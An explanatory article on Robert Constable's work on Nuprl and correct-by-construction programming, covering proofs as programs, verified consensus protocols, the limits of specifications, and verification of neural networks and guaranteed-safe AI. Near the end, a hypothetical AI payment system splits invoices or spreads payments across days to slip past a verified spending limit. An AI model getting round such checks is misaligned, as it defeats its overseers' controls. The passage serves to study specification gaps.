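# Robert Constable on proof assistants and correct-by-construction software for AI

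## Constable, Nuprl and how a proof becomes a program

Robert L. Constable (born 1942) is an American computer scientist at Cornell University whose work connects mathematical proof with computer programming. He led the building of Nuprl (pronounced "new pearl"), a proof assistant that has been in operation since 1984. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof as a person builds it. When someone uses Nuprl to prove that a task always has a solution, the system can turn the proof into a program that finds one. The proof guarantees that the program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. Programmers call such a program correct by construction.

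In March 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on risks from advanced AI, published *Robert Constable on correct-by-construction programming*, an interview by Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser asked what correct-by-construction methods are, why people use them, what prospects they have in AI, and how proof assistants would develop over the next 10 to 20 years. Constable's answers draw on about forty years of his own work, and the first answer requires a fair amount of background in logic.

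He had learned that logic from two of its founders. Alonzo Church supervised his junior thesis at Princeton, where he took his first degree in 1964. Church had devised the lambda calculus, a very small notation for functions in which one can write any computation. Constable then completed a doctorate at Wisconsin in 1968 under Stephen Kleene, a student of Church, and joined the Cornell faculty the same year. The biography attached to his summer-school lecture *Design Issues for Implemented Type Theories* (2011) sums up what he made of this training in the slogan "proofs as programs".

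Constable has supervised more than forty doctoral students at Cornell. He pressed the university to raise computing to the level of a college, and served two five-year terms as founding dean of the resulting faculty. In July 2014, four months after the interview, he received the Herbrand Award for contributions to automated reasoning. The citation, in the Association for Automated Reasoning's *Newsletter No. 107* (2014), credits him with the first theorem prover based on constructive type theory and with the development of correct-by-construction programming. In the slides of *Design Issues for Implemented Type Theories*, Constable says he thinks Cordell Green first used the phrase "correct-by-construction", for his company Kestrel.

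### From a 1971 proposal to a working system

A constructive proof that something exists shows how to compute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* describes this as a requirement that proof be algorithmic. In ordinary mathematics, one can also prove that a solution exists by deriving a contradiction from its absence, which may not reveal what the solution is. In the 1940s, Kleene worked out how to extract a computation from a constructive proof. Constable applied this to programming in 1971, when, as he recalls in *Two Lectures on Constructive Type Theory* (2015), he suggested that one could implement a constructive logic as a programming language.

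His group's first system, PL/CV, was more conventional. It was a logic for reasoning about programs in PL/C, a version of the language PL/I. The group was trying to give PL/CV richer types and merge them with the logical assertions about a program when it read the work of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, whose theory already treated types and assertions as the same thing. *Innovations in Computational Type Theory using Nuprl*, by Allen, Bickford and colleagues, describes the effect on the group's plans as dramatic. The group adopted Martin-Löf's theory as the core of its own.

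In his 1979 Cornell thesis, Joseph Bates proposed a logic in which the user works backwards from a goal to simpler subgoals, a style he called refinement. According to *Systems Background* (1995), a section of the online edition of the Nuprl book, he also proposed specific ways to extract code efficient enough for real programming from constructive proofs. The "PRL" in Nuprl stands for Proof Refinement Logic, and "nu" is the Greek letter of the version, after "micro" and "lambda".

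Constable, Allen and colleagues (1985), in *Implementing Mathematics with The Nuprl Proof Development System*, report that they had used Nuprl since June 1984. It was about 60,000 lines of Lisp, had no compiler, and by their own account could be very inefficient. They used it mainly to test the ideas behind its design.

### A proof that runs

A type describes what a piece of data or a program must be, in a form that a computer can check. Early Fortran distinguished little more than whole numbers from floating-point numbers, and did so by the first letter of the variable's name. Later languages added types for pairs, lists and functions. These types catch many mistakes, such as multiplying a number by a list, but they leave out most of what the programmer intends. For example, the type "takes a whole number and returns a whole number" fits both a function that doubles its input and one that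 squares it.

A dependent type can mention particular values, so it can specify exactly how a program's output must relate to its input. For example, a dependent type can require a program to take a natural number n and return a natural number r such that r² ≤ n < (r+1)². Only programs that compute whole-number square roots have this type.

It also reads like the theorem that every natural number has a whole-number square root. The principle of propositions as types explains why. One can read a statement as a type, and a proof of it as a program of that type. Each way of building a statement has a matching way of building data.

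| Statement | What counts as evidence for it |
|---|---|
| A and B | a pair: evidence for A and evidence for B |
| A or B | evidence for one of them, with a mark showing which |
| A ⇒ B (A implies B) | a function that turns any evidence for A into evidence for B |
| for every x, B(x) | a function that turns each x into evidence for B(x) |
| there is a y such that B(y) | a pair: a particular y, and evidence for B(y) |

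The last two rows need dependent types. Philip Wadler's *Propositions as Types* traces the correspondence between proofs and programs from the logician Haskell Curry, who noticed in 1934 that functions match implications, to the logician William Howard. Howard extended the correspondence in 1969 and proposed what are now called dependent types. Wadler also stresses that simplifying a proof is the same operation as running the program.

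The table also shows why the logic has to be constructive. In classical logic, either P or not-P holds for every statement P. Evidence for this law would be a function that takes any statement and returns a proof or a refutation of it. Constable writes this evidence as "magic(P)", and in general nobody can run it.

The proof of A ⇒ (B ⇒ A), which means that if A holds, then it still holds when B does, is the smallest useful example of a proof turning into a program. In lambda calculus notation, λ(x.b) is the function that takes x and returns b. Constable builds the proof from the top down, leaving slots in the program for the missing parts.

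1. The goal is A ⇒ (B ⇒ A). To prove an implication, assume evidence for its first part; call it x. The program so far is λ(x.slot1).
2. The goal is now B ⇒ A, with x in hand. Assume evidence y for B. The first slot becomes λ(y.slot2).
3. The goal is now A, with x and y in hand. But x is evidence for A, so x goes into the second slot and the proof is complete.

The system then fills the slots from the bottom up to produce λ(x.λ(y.x)), a program that takes x, then y, and returns x. The user chose only the proof steps, and each step came with a rule for assembling code.

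With the square root theorem, the choice of proof steps affects how fast the program runs. In *Lectures on Computational Type Theory*, Constable first proves the theorem by ordinary induction. 0 has a root, and if r is the root of n−1, then the root of n is either r or r+1. The extracted program follows the proof, working up from 0 one number at a time. He then proves the same theorem by a different induction, from n/4 (rounded down) to n. If r is the root of n/4, then the root of n is either 2r or 2r+1, and a single comparison determines which. The program extracted from this proof calls itself on n/4. For n = 1,000,000, the first program calls itself a million times and the second ten times. Both programs are correct and have the same type, so a person who wants fast code has to look for a proof that produces it.

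### Where Nuprl differs from Coq and Agda

Nuprl's best-known relatives, Coq (now called Rocq) and Agda, are based on the same principle. Coq grew out of Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet's *The Calculus of Constructions*, while Agda is closer to Martin-Löf's later theory. In both, a type checker decides mechanically whether a statement makes sense before anyone tries to prove it. In Nuprl, the user has to prove that a statement makes sense, either beforehand or while proving the statement itself.

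Constable explains that Coq and Agda begin with a typed programming language, while Nuprl begins with an untyped one, like Lisp, and defines its types on top of that. A Nuprl user can therefore write any program and ask afterwards what type it has. For example, a program might take a function f and try f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on until it finds a zero. If f has no zero, the search never ends. Allen and colleagues still give this program a type, in which the input is any f that has a zero and the output is a number. To use it on a particular f, someone has to prove that f has a zero, and no algorithm can do that in every case.

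A second reason a Nuprl program does not carry its own certificate is that extraction can leave out the difficult part of a proof. Suppose it is a deep theorem that f(x) = 0 for every x. The evidence Nuprl extracts is only a trivial constant function, since there is nothing to compute. Nuprl offers a more general programming language than Coq, but it checks less automatically, so its users have to supply extra proofs.

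### Factoring 24,750

The worked example in the interview is factorization. The fundamental theorem of arithmetic states that every natural number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. Constable gave Muehlhauser the first part of it, that a factorization exists, as a type:

`(n:N++) → (lst:List[Prime x Nat] where n = prod(lst))`

Here N++ is the type of natural numbers greater than 1. The output is a list of pairs, each containing a prime and a natural number as its exponent, and `prod` raises each prime to its exponent and multiplies the results. The type is dependent because the condition after "where" requires the product to equal the input, n. Given 24,750, a program of this type can return `[(2,1),(3,2),(5,3),(11,1)]`, because 2 x 3² x 5³ x 11 = 24,750. Constable says that first-year undergraduates solve the exercise quite easily, especially if they have a fast test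 for primes.

The type allows more than one answer for the same number, although Constable also says that it describes the factorization task completely. The list `[(2,1),(3,2),(5,3),(7,0),(11,1)]` has the right type too, because his natural numbers start at 0 and 7 to the power 0 is 1. The list `[(2,1),(3,1),(3,1),(5,3),(11,1)]`, in which 3 appears twice, also has the right type, and both lists keep it in any other order. A program that added `(7,0)` to every answer it could would pass the type checker and, by the definition, be correct by construction.

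Constable points out that the full theorem requires uniqueness. He says the type systems can express this with a further function, `normalize`, that converts any factorization into a standard one, in which the primes come in order and each is raised to the highest power possible. Taken literally, this definition still allows the list with the stray (7,0), because its primes are in order and 7 to the power 0 is the highest power of 7 that divides 24,750. The definition must also require every exponent to be at least 1. With that condition, and with the primes in strictly increasing order, exactly one list remains for each n.

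This is a small slip in an informal description. A proof assistant would have exposed it as soon as someone tried to prove uniqueness, because the proof would fail. But a user who stopped at the first type would have a finished, machine-checked proof and no warning.

So a program is correct only relative to its type, and the type includes every definition it relies on. If `prime` wrongly counted 9 as a prime, the checker would accept 9 as a factor. The proof does not cover anything the type omits, such as running time in the square root example. Constable allows for this in *Automated Reasoning*, his Herbrand Award talk, when he says that programmers learn to prove that systems meet their specifications and also to test the specifications "against behaviors and models".

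### What the guarantee covers

Ordinary testing can reveal errors that nobody anticipated, but only on the inputs tried. A tester who runs the factoring program on 24,750 and looks at the output will notice a stray (7,0) at once, but won't know for certain whether the program works on 24,751. A proof covers every number greater than 1, but only for the property that somebody wrote down.

Verifying finished code gives the same kind of guarantee as correct-by-construction programming, but the work happens in a different order. The program already exists, perhaps written for speed by people who never meant to prove anything about it, and the verifier has to find a proof that it meets its specification. In Constable's method, the programmer starts with the specification and develops the program and its proof together. In the interview, he puts Agda, Coq and Nuprl on the "synthesis side" and systems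 such as ACL2, Isabelle-HOL and PVS on the "verification side".

Constable also counts it as correct by construction when a programmer writes `factor` by hand and a checker confirms its type. Extraction from a proof is one variant of the method. The 1985 book describes a mode of using Nuprl in which the user supplies only an outline of a proof, which is enough to yield a program that runs but not to guarantee that it is correct. In a stricter mode, the user completes the proof, and Constable and colleagues call only this "verified programming". They also write that in Nuprl "it is impossible to develop an incorrect proof", which holds only if the rules of the logic are sound and the Lisp code applies them correctly.

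The same idea applies when the specification describes security. Constable told Muehlhauser that when a type system can express security properties, the programs that pass its checks are secure by construction. The lesson of the stray 7 applies here too, and the stakes are higher because an attacker will look for whatever the specification left out.

Constable warns that in both kinds of programming the specification includes assumptions about the computing environment, such as which machines in a network are connected. If the network changes unexpectedly, the proof is still valid, but it applies to conditions that no longer exist, and the types no longer guarantee correct behavior. He therefore considers it very important to document these assumptions. He thinks they are stable for many problems, and he calls the method extremely effective in those cases.

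A program that factors numbers on a single computer needs few assumptions of this kind. Multi-Paxos, the protocol Constable cited in the interview as his group's recent achievement, needs many more because it has to keep several computers in agreement while some of them fail.

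## Verified distributed protocols as evidence that the method scales

A database that has to survive the failure of a computer runs on several computers, called replicas, each holding a full copy of the data. The copies stay identical only if every replica carries out the same commands in the same order. Suppose an account holds $1,000, and one client deposits $100 while another adds 10% interest. A replica that handles the deposit first ends up with $1,210, while one that adds the interest first ends up with $1,200.

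To prevent this, the replicas run a consensus protocol, a set of rules by which several computers agree on one value even if some of them fail. The replicas agree on which command comes first, then which comes second, and so on. Multi-Paxos does this by repeating Paxos, a protocol that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport invented. *Formally Generating Adaptive Security Protocols* (2013), Constable's final report from Cornell University to the Air Force Research Laboratory, lists Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the users of Multi-Paxos. Constable adds that engineers are very reluctant to modify Multi-Paxos because it is so hard to implement correctly.

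### Why testing is not enough

From the outside, a crashed computer looks the same as a slow one, and messages can arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. If four replicas each send one vote to all four, themselves included, each replica can receive the votes in 24 different orders. A single round of voting therefore has 24⁴, or 331,776, possible combinations, not counting crashes or further rounds. A tester can try only a small fraction of the cases that arise in a long run. Model checkers, which automatically search a system's possible states, cover more, but they usually check a simplified model of the code and may not get through all of its states.

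Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no consensus protocol can guarantee a decision if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. Designers therefore distinguish safety properties, which mean that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which mean that a required event eventually happens. A consensus protocol should have its safety properties under all the conditions it was designed for, but it can guarantee liveness only when conditions are favorable enough.

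The Cornell group proved two safety properties of the protocol. Agreement means it never announces two different commands for the same position in the sequence, and validity means it announces only commands that somebody proposed.

### From an EventML program to a proof

The group writes its protocols in EventML, a small programming language for systems that react to messages. Lamport's logical clock, which is much simpler than a consensus protocol, is enough to show how the method works.

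Clocks on different computers never agree exactly, so Lamport numbered events instead of timing them. Each computer keeps a counter. When a numbered message arrives, the computer sets its counter to 1 more than the larger of the two numbers, and puts the new value on any reply. If computer A's counter is at 3 and a message numbered 7 arrives, the counter goes to 8, and A's reply carries an 8. If computer B's counter is at 5 when the reply arrives, it goes to 9. If a late message numbered 2 then reaches B, the counter goes to 10. The property to prove is that if one event could have influenced another, the first has the smaller number.

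In EventML, the programmer writes down the counter's starting value, the rule for updating it, and what to send. The compiler turns this into a logical description and an executable program. The description uses the logic of events, a theory of messages and their causes that Mark Bickford and Constable developed. An event is usually the arrival of a message at a particular computer. The clock's description amounts to the rule that a computer sends a message numbered n exactly when a message numbered t has just arrived, its counter was c beforehand, and n = max(c, t) + 1.

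Nuprl then proves automatically that the program sends exactly the messages in the description. It can do this because EventML builds every protocol from a small set of operators, such as one that runs two processes side by side and one that starts a new process when a certain event occurs. The group has already proved, for each operator, that the running version implements the logical version, so Nuprl only has to combine these proofs for a new protocol.

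A person still has to prove that the description has the property they want. Nuprl helps by generating a formula, called an inductive logical form, that specifies what must have happened earlier for a computer to send a given kind of message. With it, the person can trace any message back to its causes. For the clock, the person has only two kinds of step to check. The counter rises from c to at least c + 1 between one event and the next on the same computer, and the number rises from t to at least t + 1 between the sending of a message numbered t and its arrival. Every chain of influence consists of such steps, so the numbers always rise along it.

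The second step assumes that nobody forges messages. If an attacker changed the 8 on A's reply to a 2, B's counter would go from 5 to 6, and the counters would show the reply arriving before A sent it. Rahli, Guaspari and colleagues (2017), in *EventML*, make this assumption for every distributed system they verify. They note that their tool does not enforce it, so whoever runs the system has to prevent forgery by other means, such as encryption.

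### Proving a consensus protocol

The group's simplest consensus protocol, 2/3 consensus, uses 3F + 1 replicas to tolerate F crashes. With F = 1, each of the four replicas votes for a command and sends its vote to all four. It then waits for three votes, since the fourth replica may have crashed. If all three are for the same command, that command wins. Otherwise, the replica starts another round and votes for whichever command had two of the three votes.

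Agreement follows from a counting argument. No replica votes twice in a round, and any two groups of three out of four replicas have at least two members in common. Two different commands therefore can't both get three votes in the same round. Suppose command c gets three votes, but one replica counts a different group of three and finds that the votes differ. At least two of the votes it counted are for c, so it votes for c in the next round. Every other replica that goes on does the same, so no other command can win later. The Nuprl proof uses the same argument for any F, by induction on the number of rounds.

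The argument does not show that the voting ends. Suppose two replicas vote for x and two for y. The first two might each count two votes for x and one for y, while the other two each count one for x and two for y. Each replica then votes the same way again, and this can go on forever if the messages keep arriving in the same order.

Rahli and colleagues report that they specified 2/3 consensus and proved its two safety properties in two days. Nuprl automatically proved eight properties of the protocol's state machines, which record information such as the votes received so far. The researchers proved eight other lemmas with Nuprl's help, three of them trivial. They have also used the method to prove the safety properties of Multi-Paxos.

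The two days do not include the years of work on the tools. The Air Force project ran from May 2008 to October 2012. The group started with 2/3 consensus in 2009, had proven versions of 2/3 consensus and leader election in 2010, and had a proven version of a simple form of Paxos in 2011. Constable had expected the existing logic of events to be enough for Paxos, but the group couldn't synthesize the core of the protocol in a reasonable time and had to extend the logic, in particular with the operator that starts new processes. The work on the tools did make later work faster. Work that had taken two months in 2011 took two weeks by the end of the project.

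### What the safety proofs leave out

Proofs of agreement and validity cannot rule out a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever, because a protocol that never announces anything has both properties. By 2017, Rahli and colleagues had not proved liveness even for 2/3 consensus. They had started, but found the proofs tedious and wanted to build automation first. By then, the developers of IronFleet, a different verification framework, had proved safety and liveness for their implementation of Paxos.

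### ShadowDB

According to the Air Force report, Robbert van Renesse, Nicolas Schiper and Vincent Rahli led the work on ShadowDB, a replicated database that uses the verified protocols. ShadowDB is built on Aneris, a broadcast service that delivers messages to all replicas in the same order. Rahli's slides, *EventML* (2015), list two ways ShadowDB can keep its replicas identical. In state machine replication, every replica carries out every command in the agreed order. In primary-backup replication, one replica carries out the commands and sends the results to the others.

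A database also needs its protocols to run fast, so Rahli and colleagues built a tool in Nuprl that optimizes the generated programs automatically and proves that each optimized program behaves like the original. The safety proofs therefore still apply to the optimized programs.

### Where bugs remain

The trusted base of a verified system is everything that the proof's guarantee depends on but the proof does not cover. For ShadowDB, it includes Nuprl itself, the interpreters that run the generated programs, the translator that turns them into faster Lisp code, and the Lisp compiler. It also includes the code that sends and receives messages, the operating system, the database software on each replica, and the hand-written Java that connects the parts.

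In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues investigated how much such gaps matter in practice. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs in three verified systems: IronFleet's implementation of Multi-Paxos; Verdi's implementation of Raft, an alternative to Paxos; and Chapar, a distributed data store. To look for bugs, they read the code, fed the systems duplicated and reordered messages, and simulated disk errors.

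| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The layer connecting verified code to the network, disk and memory | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Most of the bugs in the connecting layer were ordinary programming mistakes with serious consequences. Verdi, for example, erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another Verdi bug came from a verified function whose proof did not cover memory use. When a replica fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server.

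The IronFleet specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the property they had set out to prove. But a programmer who relied on the proof for a payment system might well have assumed that it covered exactly-once execution.

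The empty first row is impressive, given how many protocol bugs Fonseca and colleagues found in the records of mature unverified systems. It suggests that verification works for the parts it covers. But the sample is only three research prototypes, and a search can miss bugs. The study did not include Nuprl, but ShadowDB has the same kind of boundary between verified and hand-written code, and I expect most of its remaining bugs to be there.

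### What "attack-tolerant" and "deployed" meant

Constable told Muehlhauser that the group had made its version of Multi-Paxos attack-tolerant, "which is a form of security". However, the proofs assume that replicas fail only by crashing, which *Formal Specification, Verification, and Implementation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Rahli, Guaspari and colleagues, 2015) defines as ceasing all communication. An attacker who takes over a replica could instead make it send conflicting messages to other replicas, an example of a Byzantine failure. A modified form of 2/3 consensus can tolerate F Byzantine failures, but it needs 5F + 1 replicas, or six instead of four when F = 1.

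According to the Air Force report, Constable's group could relatively easily generate 27 variants of a protocol, all provably equivalent but with different code. ShadowDB could switch between variants while running, or between Paxos and 2/3 consensus, so that an attack designed for one version might fail against the next. The group tested this defense against attacks that made processes fail, and the system survived.

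Constable also had a theoretical reason for switching. He had proved a constructive version of the 1985 impossibility theorem. His version implies that if an attacker controls the network and has a constructive proof that a protocol can always still reach a decision, the attacker can prevent it from ever reaching one. The only defense is to change the protocol.

Switching between variants protects against attacks on a particular piece of code, but not against weaknesses in the specification and assumptions that all the variants share. If an attacker can forge messages, for example, the proofs no longer apply to any of the 27 variants.

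The evidence from deployment is also limited. Constable said in the interview that a database system was using the protocol, and Rahli and colleagues call that system deployed. It was ShadowDB, which members of the Cornell group had built themselves. In the Air Force report, Constable calls it "our current test bed system" and names no outside organization that used it. ShadowDB therefore shows that the generated code could run a replicated database in the group's own experiments, but not how well that code would work over years of use by people outside the group.

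### Keeping proofs up to date

Software that people use for years also changes, and each change can invalidate a proof. Constable claimed in 2013 that formal theories are not brittle. In the Air Force report, he counts the ability to quickly replay a system's whole development after a modification among the group's most effective technologies. But in 2015 he acknowledged that no convincing technology yet existed for redoing proofs as systems change.

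If a programmer makes a logical clock's counter go up by 5 instead of 1, the old proof works almost unchanged, because the numbers still rise at every step. If the counter instead returns to 0 after a restart, the claim that it always rises on the same computer is false. Replaying the proof will reveal the problem, but someone then has to find a new argument, a weaker property or a better design. In 2017, Rahli and colleagues were still building support for replaying large proofs after changes to a specification.

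The developers of Verdi had the same problem with their proof of Raft. In the slides for their talk on *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, Wilcox, Anton and colleagues (2016) call reverification "inevitable". One of their remedies was to write interface lemmas for parts of the system. An interface lemma states what a part guarantees and hides how it works, so other proofs rely only on the lemma. When a part changes, someone has to prove its lemma again, but the other proofs can stay as they are if the lemma still holds.

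## Which parts of an AI system could be correct by construction

The designers of a consensus protocol can write down what it must do before writing code. Muehlhauser's second question was whether the same approach could work for methods people usually call artificial intelligence. Constable's answer was "a clear yes" for automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions by explicit rules of logic. But he doubted that proof was the right tool for machine learning, in which developers build a system by adjusting it to data.

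Constable's positive answer depends partly on what he counts as AI. He includes proof assistants because they use reasoning tools that AI researchers developed, and he mentions that the early Boyer-Moore prover came out of the AI department at Edinburgh. Most people in 2026 use the term mainly for learned systems, so his answer covers only a small part of what they mean. His example still shows what kind of component the method suits.

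### Checking Nuprl's rules in Coq

If one of Nuprl's rules is wrong, someone may be able to prove a false statement, and from that, anything else. Abhishek Anand and Vincent Rahli admit in *Towards a formally verified proof assistant* (2014) that Nuprl's developers added an inconsistent rule at least once, even after discussing its validity extensively. Agda's type checker once had a bug that let a user prove a contradiction. At the time of the interview, Anand and Rahli were using Coq to check Nuprl's rules, including new ones they wanted to add.

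They first defined in Coq what a Nuprl program is and how it runs. They then defined what each type means, using a method from Stuart Allen's 1987 Cornell thesis. Allen treated a type as a relation that determines which programs are equal members of it. In the type of integers, 2 + 2 and 4 are equal because both compute to 4. A program belongs to a type if the relation holds between the program and itself. A program that runs forever never computes to an integer, so it is not equal to itself in that type and does not belong to it. Two functions are equal if they turn equal inputs into equal outputs.

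Under these definitions, a rule is correct if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are true. For example, one rule lets the user conclude that f(a) belongs to B if f is a function from A to B and a belongs to A. That rule's correctness follows directly from the definition of a function type. Other rules need much longer arguments, and Anand and Rahli found at least one minor mistake in an earlier extension of Nuprl, which they fixed with its author's help.

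By 2014, more than 70 of Nuprl's rules had been proved correct. Constable (2016), in *FOM comment*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, puts the number at over a hundred. A Nuprl proof is a tree of rule applications, so if every rule is correct, the statement at the root is true. Nobody could use such rules to prove that 0 = 1, because a proof would be a member of the corresponding type, and that type has no members.

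This result holds only if Coq is itself consistent. Anand and Rahli used a second proof assistant because, by a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, a logic this rich cannot define its own semantics. They also expected to catch more mistakes if the two systems were not too similar. In December 2013, Coq users learned that an axiom they had thought safe led to a contradiction, apparently because Coq accepted more recursive programs than the published theory allowed. Anand and Rahli did not use that axiom, but they did add a form of the axiom of choice to model Nuprl's whole hierarchy of types. Without it, they checked only the first three levels.

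The check also doesn't cover the Nuprl software. Anand and Rahli proved theorems about a mathematical description of Nuprl, so the Lisp code that people run could still apply a correct rule wrongly. They therefore built a small proof checker in Coq from the verified rules. If someone translates a Nuprl proof into this form and Coq accepts it, trusting the proof no longer requires trusting the Lisp code. They left automating the translation for later. In *A Verified Theorem Prover Backend Supported by a Monotonic Library* (2018), Rahli, Cohen and Bickford added a library to the Coq model and proved that the standard operations on the library keep it valid. Other groups had already gone further with simpler logics. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis, for example, verified a prover called Milawa down to its machine code.

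In his 2016 message, Constable quotes Larry Paulson, who helped create Isabelle. Paulson finds it "perverse" to demand that proof assistants be verified and then trust them to verify themselves, and he also wants proofs that people can read. His own confidence comes from daily use, in which even a tiny error in the setup keeps a proof assistant from proving a statement.

The Cornell group then used the Coq model to extend Nuprl. Suppose a program takes an infinite sequence of numbers and returns a single number. It can read only finitely many entries before it answers, so it should give the same answer for any other sequence that starts with those entries. The Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer made this a principle, though it fails for functions in ordinary mathematics. Mark Bickford and Rahli proved a version of the principle in the Coq model and showed how to turn it into a rule of Nuprl.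 Because the proof came before the rule, this is a better example of correctness by construction than the check of the older rules.

### Checking what a learned system produces

Constable's example of machine learning also comes from work on Nuprl. In 2002, Regina Barzilay and Lillian Lee used learning algorithms to improve a system that translates Nuprl's mathematics into English. A good translation is one that people find clear, and nobody has a formal type that defines clear English. Constable told Muehlhauser that the criteria for success are "more empirical" in machine learning, and that it does not necessarily make sense to use correct-by-construction programming for such work. If a correct translation were critical, he would probably try to capture the meaning of the English and compare it with the original mathematics, rather than try to prove anything about the learning algorithm.

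He covers all this in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument might run as follows:

1. A program can be correct by construction only if someone can state its task as a type.
2. People use machine learning for tasks that nobody can state in this way.
3. In some of these tasks, one can still compare an individual output with a formal original.
4. Where errors matter, one should therefore check the output and leave the learning algorithm unproved.

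The second step is a stronger claim than any Constable made, but without it there is no general reason to give up on proving properties of the learned system.

To see how the comparison would work, take the theorem that no even number greater than 2 is prime. Suppose the system translates it as "No even number is prime." The sentence is clear and a reader might well let it pass. Turned back into logic, it can be set beside the original:

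| | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Original | for every n, if n is even and n > 2, then n is not prime |
| Translation | for every n, if n is even, then n is not prime |

The translation implies the original, but not the other way around, because 2 is even and prime. Anyone who tries to prove the two equivalent will get stuck at n = 2 and discover the missing condition.

However, equivalence is too weak a test in general. If the system had written "No even number greater than 10 is prime", both its sentence and the original would be true. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so a proof assistant could prove that each implies the other, even though the translation no longer covers 4, 6, 8 and 10. A checker also has to compare the parts of the statements, which here would show that one condition includes 4 and the other does not. Nuprl's equality between types distinguishes some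 true statements from each other. As Anand and Rahli point out, 0 = 0 and 1 = 1 are different types in Nuprl.

The other difficulty is choosing what turns the English back into logic. A learned system might recognize the theorem and restore the missing "greater than 2", and the bad translation would then pass. Whatever does this job is part of the trusted base. Constable thought correct-by-construction programming would help here, in programs that understand mathematical language. He recommended a 1994 book by Aarne Ranta that uses constructive type theory to give sentences an exact meaning. A program built on such a grammar would take "No even number is prime" literally, as a checker must. It would also reject many sentences that a human reader understands easily.

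Checking outputs is most attractive when a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognize. For example, if a learned program guesses the prime factors of a large number, a small verified program can multiply the guesses together and test whether each one is prime. The verified program will reject every wrong answer, however unreliable the learned program is. But it can't ensure that the learned program ever finds a right answer, so the system could be safe but useless, like the consensus protocol that never announces anything.

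### What people can prove about neural networks

In the abstract of his 2015 lectures, Constable says type theory is valuable in understanding "the limits and hazards of deep learning", the kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The lecture notes do not develop the remark, and his 2016 message is about checking proof assistants, so it is unclear which limits and hazards he meant or how type theory would help with them.

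Other researchers have found properties of neural networks that they can state exactly and prove. The standard example is robustness to small changes in the input. A network N that labels images is robust at a particular image x if N(x′) = N(x) for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a small amount ε. This is a "for every" statement like the ones Nuprl's users prove, and it covers far more images than anyone could test.

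A small example shows how such a proof can work. Imagine a network with one input, x, and two internal units:

- a = max(0, x + 1)
- b = max(0, x)

The network's score is a − b, and it accepts the input if the score is above 0.25. Most units in modern networks similarly compute a weighted sum and then apply a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. The claim to prove is that the network accepts every x from −0.5 to 0.5.

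The quickest method is to compute a range for each unit. Over these inputs, a lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and b lies between 0 and 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This bound is too low to prove the claim because it combines the smallest a with the largest b, and no single input produces both.

The verifier can fix this by splitting the range at x = 0, where b changes behavior. If x is between −0.5 and 0, then b is 0 and a is at least 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5. If x is between 0 and 0.5, then a is at least 1 and b is at most 0.5, so the score is again at least 0.5. The score is above 0.25 in both cases, which proves the claim for every input in the range.

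Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce 2⁵⁰, or more than a quadrillion. Practical tools compute tighter bounds to settle most cases without splitting, but size remains a central problem. Researchers measure progress in an annual competition, which gives every tool the same kinds of networks and specifications in standard file formats. In 2025, 8 teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 round, held in Lisbon, again compared the tools on scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

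This work shows that the second step of the argument is too strong, because a task with no complete specification may still have parts that people can specify. But proving that a network is robust doesn't show that its labels are right, so people still have to test them. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. A network that mistakes one stop sign for a speed limit may be robust there too, in which case the proof guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every similar image.

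The verifier also usually starts from a finished network, so in Constable's terms this is verification, not correctness by construction. A learning algorithm adjusts a network to data, and these proofs cover only the particular network that results, so they don't contradict his advice about learning algorithms. If the developers retrain the network, they need a new proof.

### Proposals for AI with safety guarantees

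The third step of the argument needs a formal original, and much of what people ask AI systems to do doesn't have one. Suppose a company lets an AI system pay its invoices. The company can specify that no payment may exceed $500 without a manager's approval, and a small verified program can block any payment that breaks the rule. But the system can still pay a $900 invoice in two parts of $450. If the company adds a daily limit, the system can pay on two different days. As with the factorization type, the proof covers only the rule somebody wrote down.

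Honesty is harder to specify. Whether a report to the manager is honest depends on what the system had reason to believe and how the manager will interpret the report. A checker can compare the amounts in the report with the bank records, but it has no similar record for checking whether the report leaves out something the manager would have wanted to know.

Some researchers nevertheless want proofs to be central to making advanced AI safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for building AI systems that provably meet requirements written by people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according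 to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

Constable did not discuss these proposals in the interview, but they closely resemble his work. The assumptions behind his consensus protocols, such as that nobody forges messages, serve as the world model. However, an AI system may have to deal with people, while a protocol deals with only a few kinds of network events.

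For example, the specification for a hospital delivery cart might be that it must never be moving when it touches a person. The cart travels at up to 1 meter per second and can stop within half a second. If people in the world model move at no more than 2 meters per second, the gap between the cart and a person can shrink by at most 1.5 meters while the cart is stopping. A controller that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 meters will therefore meet the specification, as long as its sensors work.

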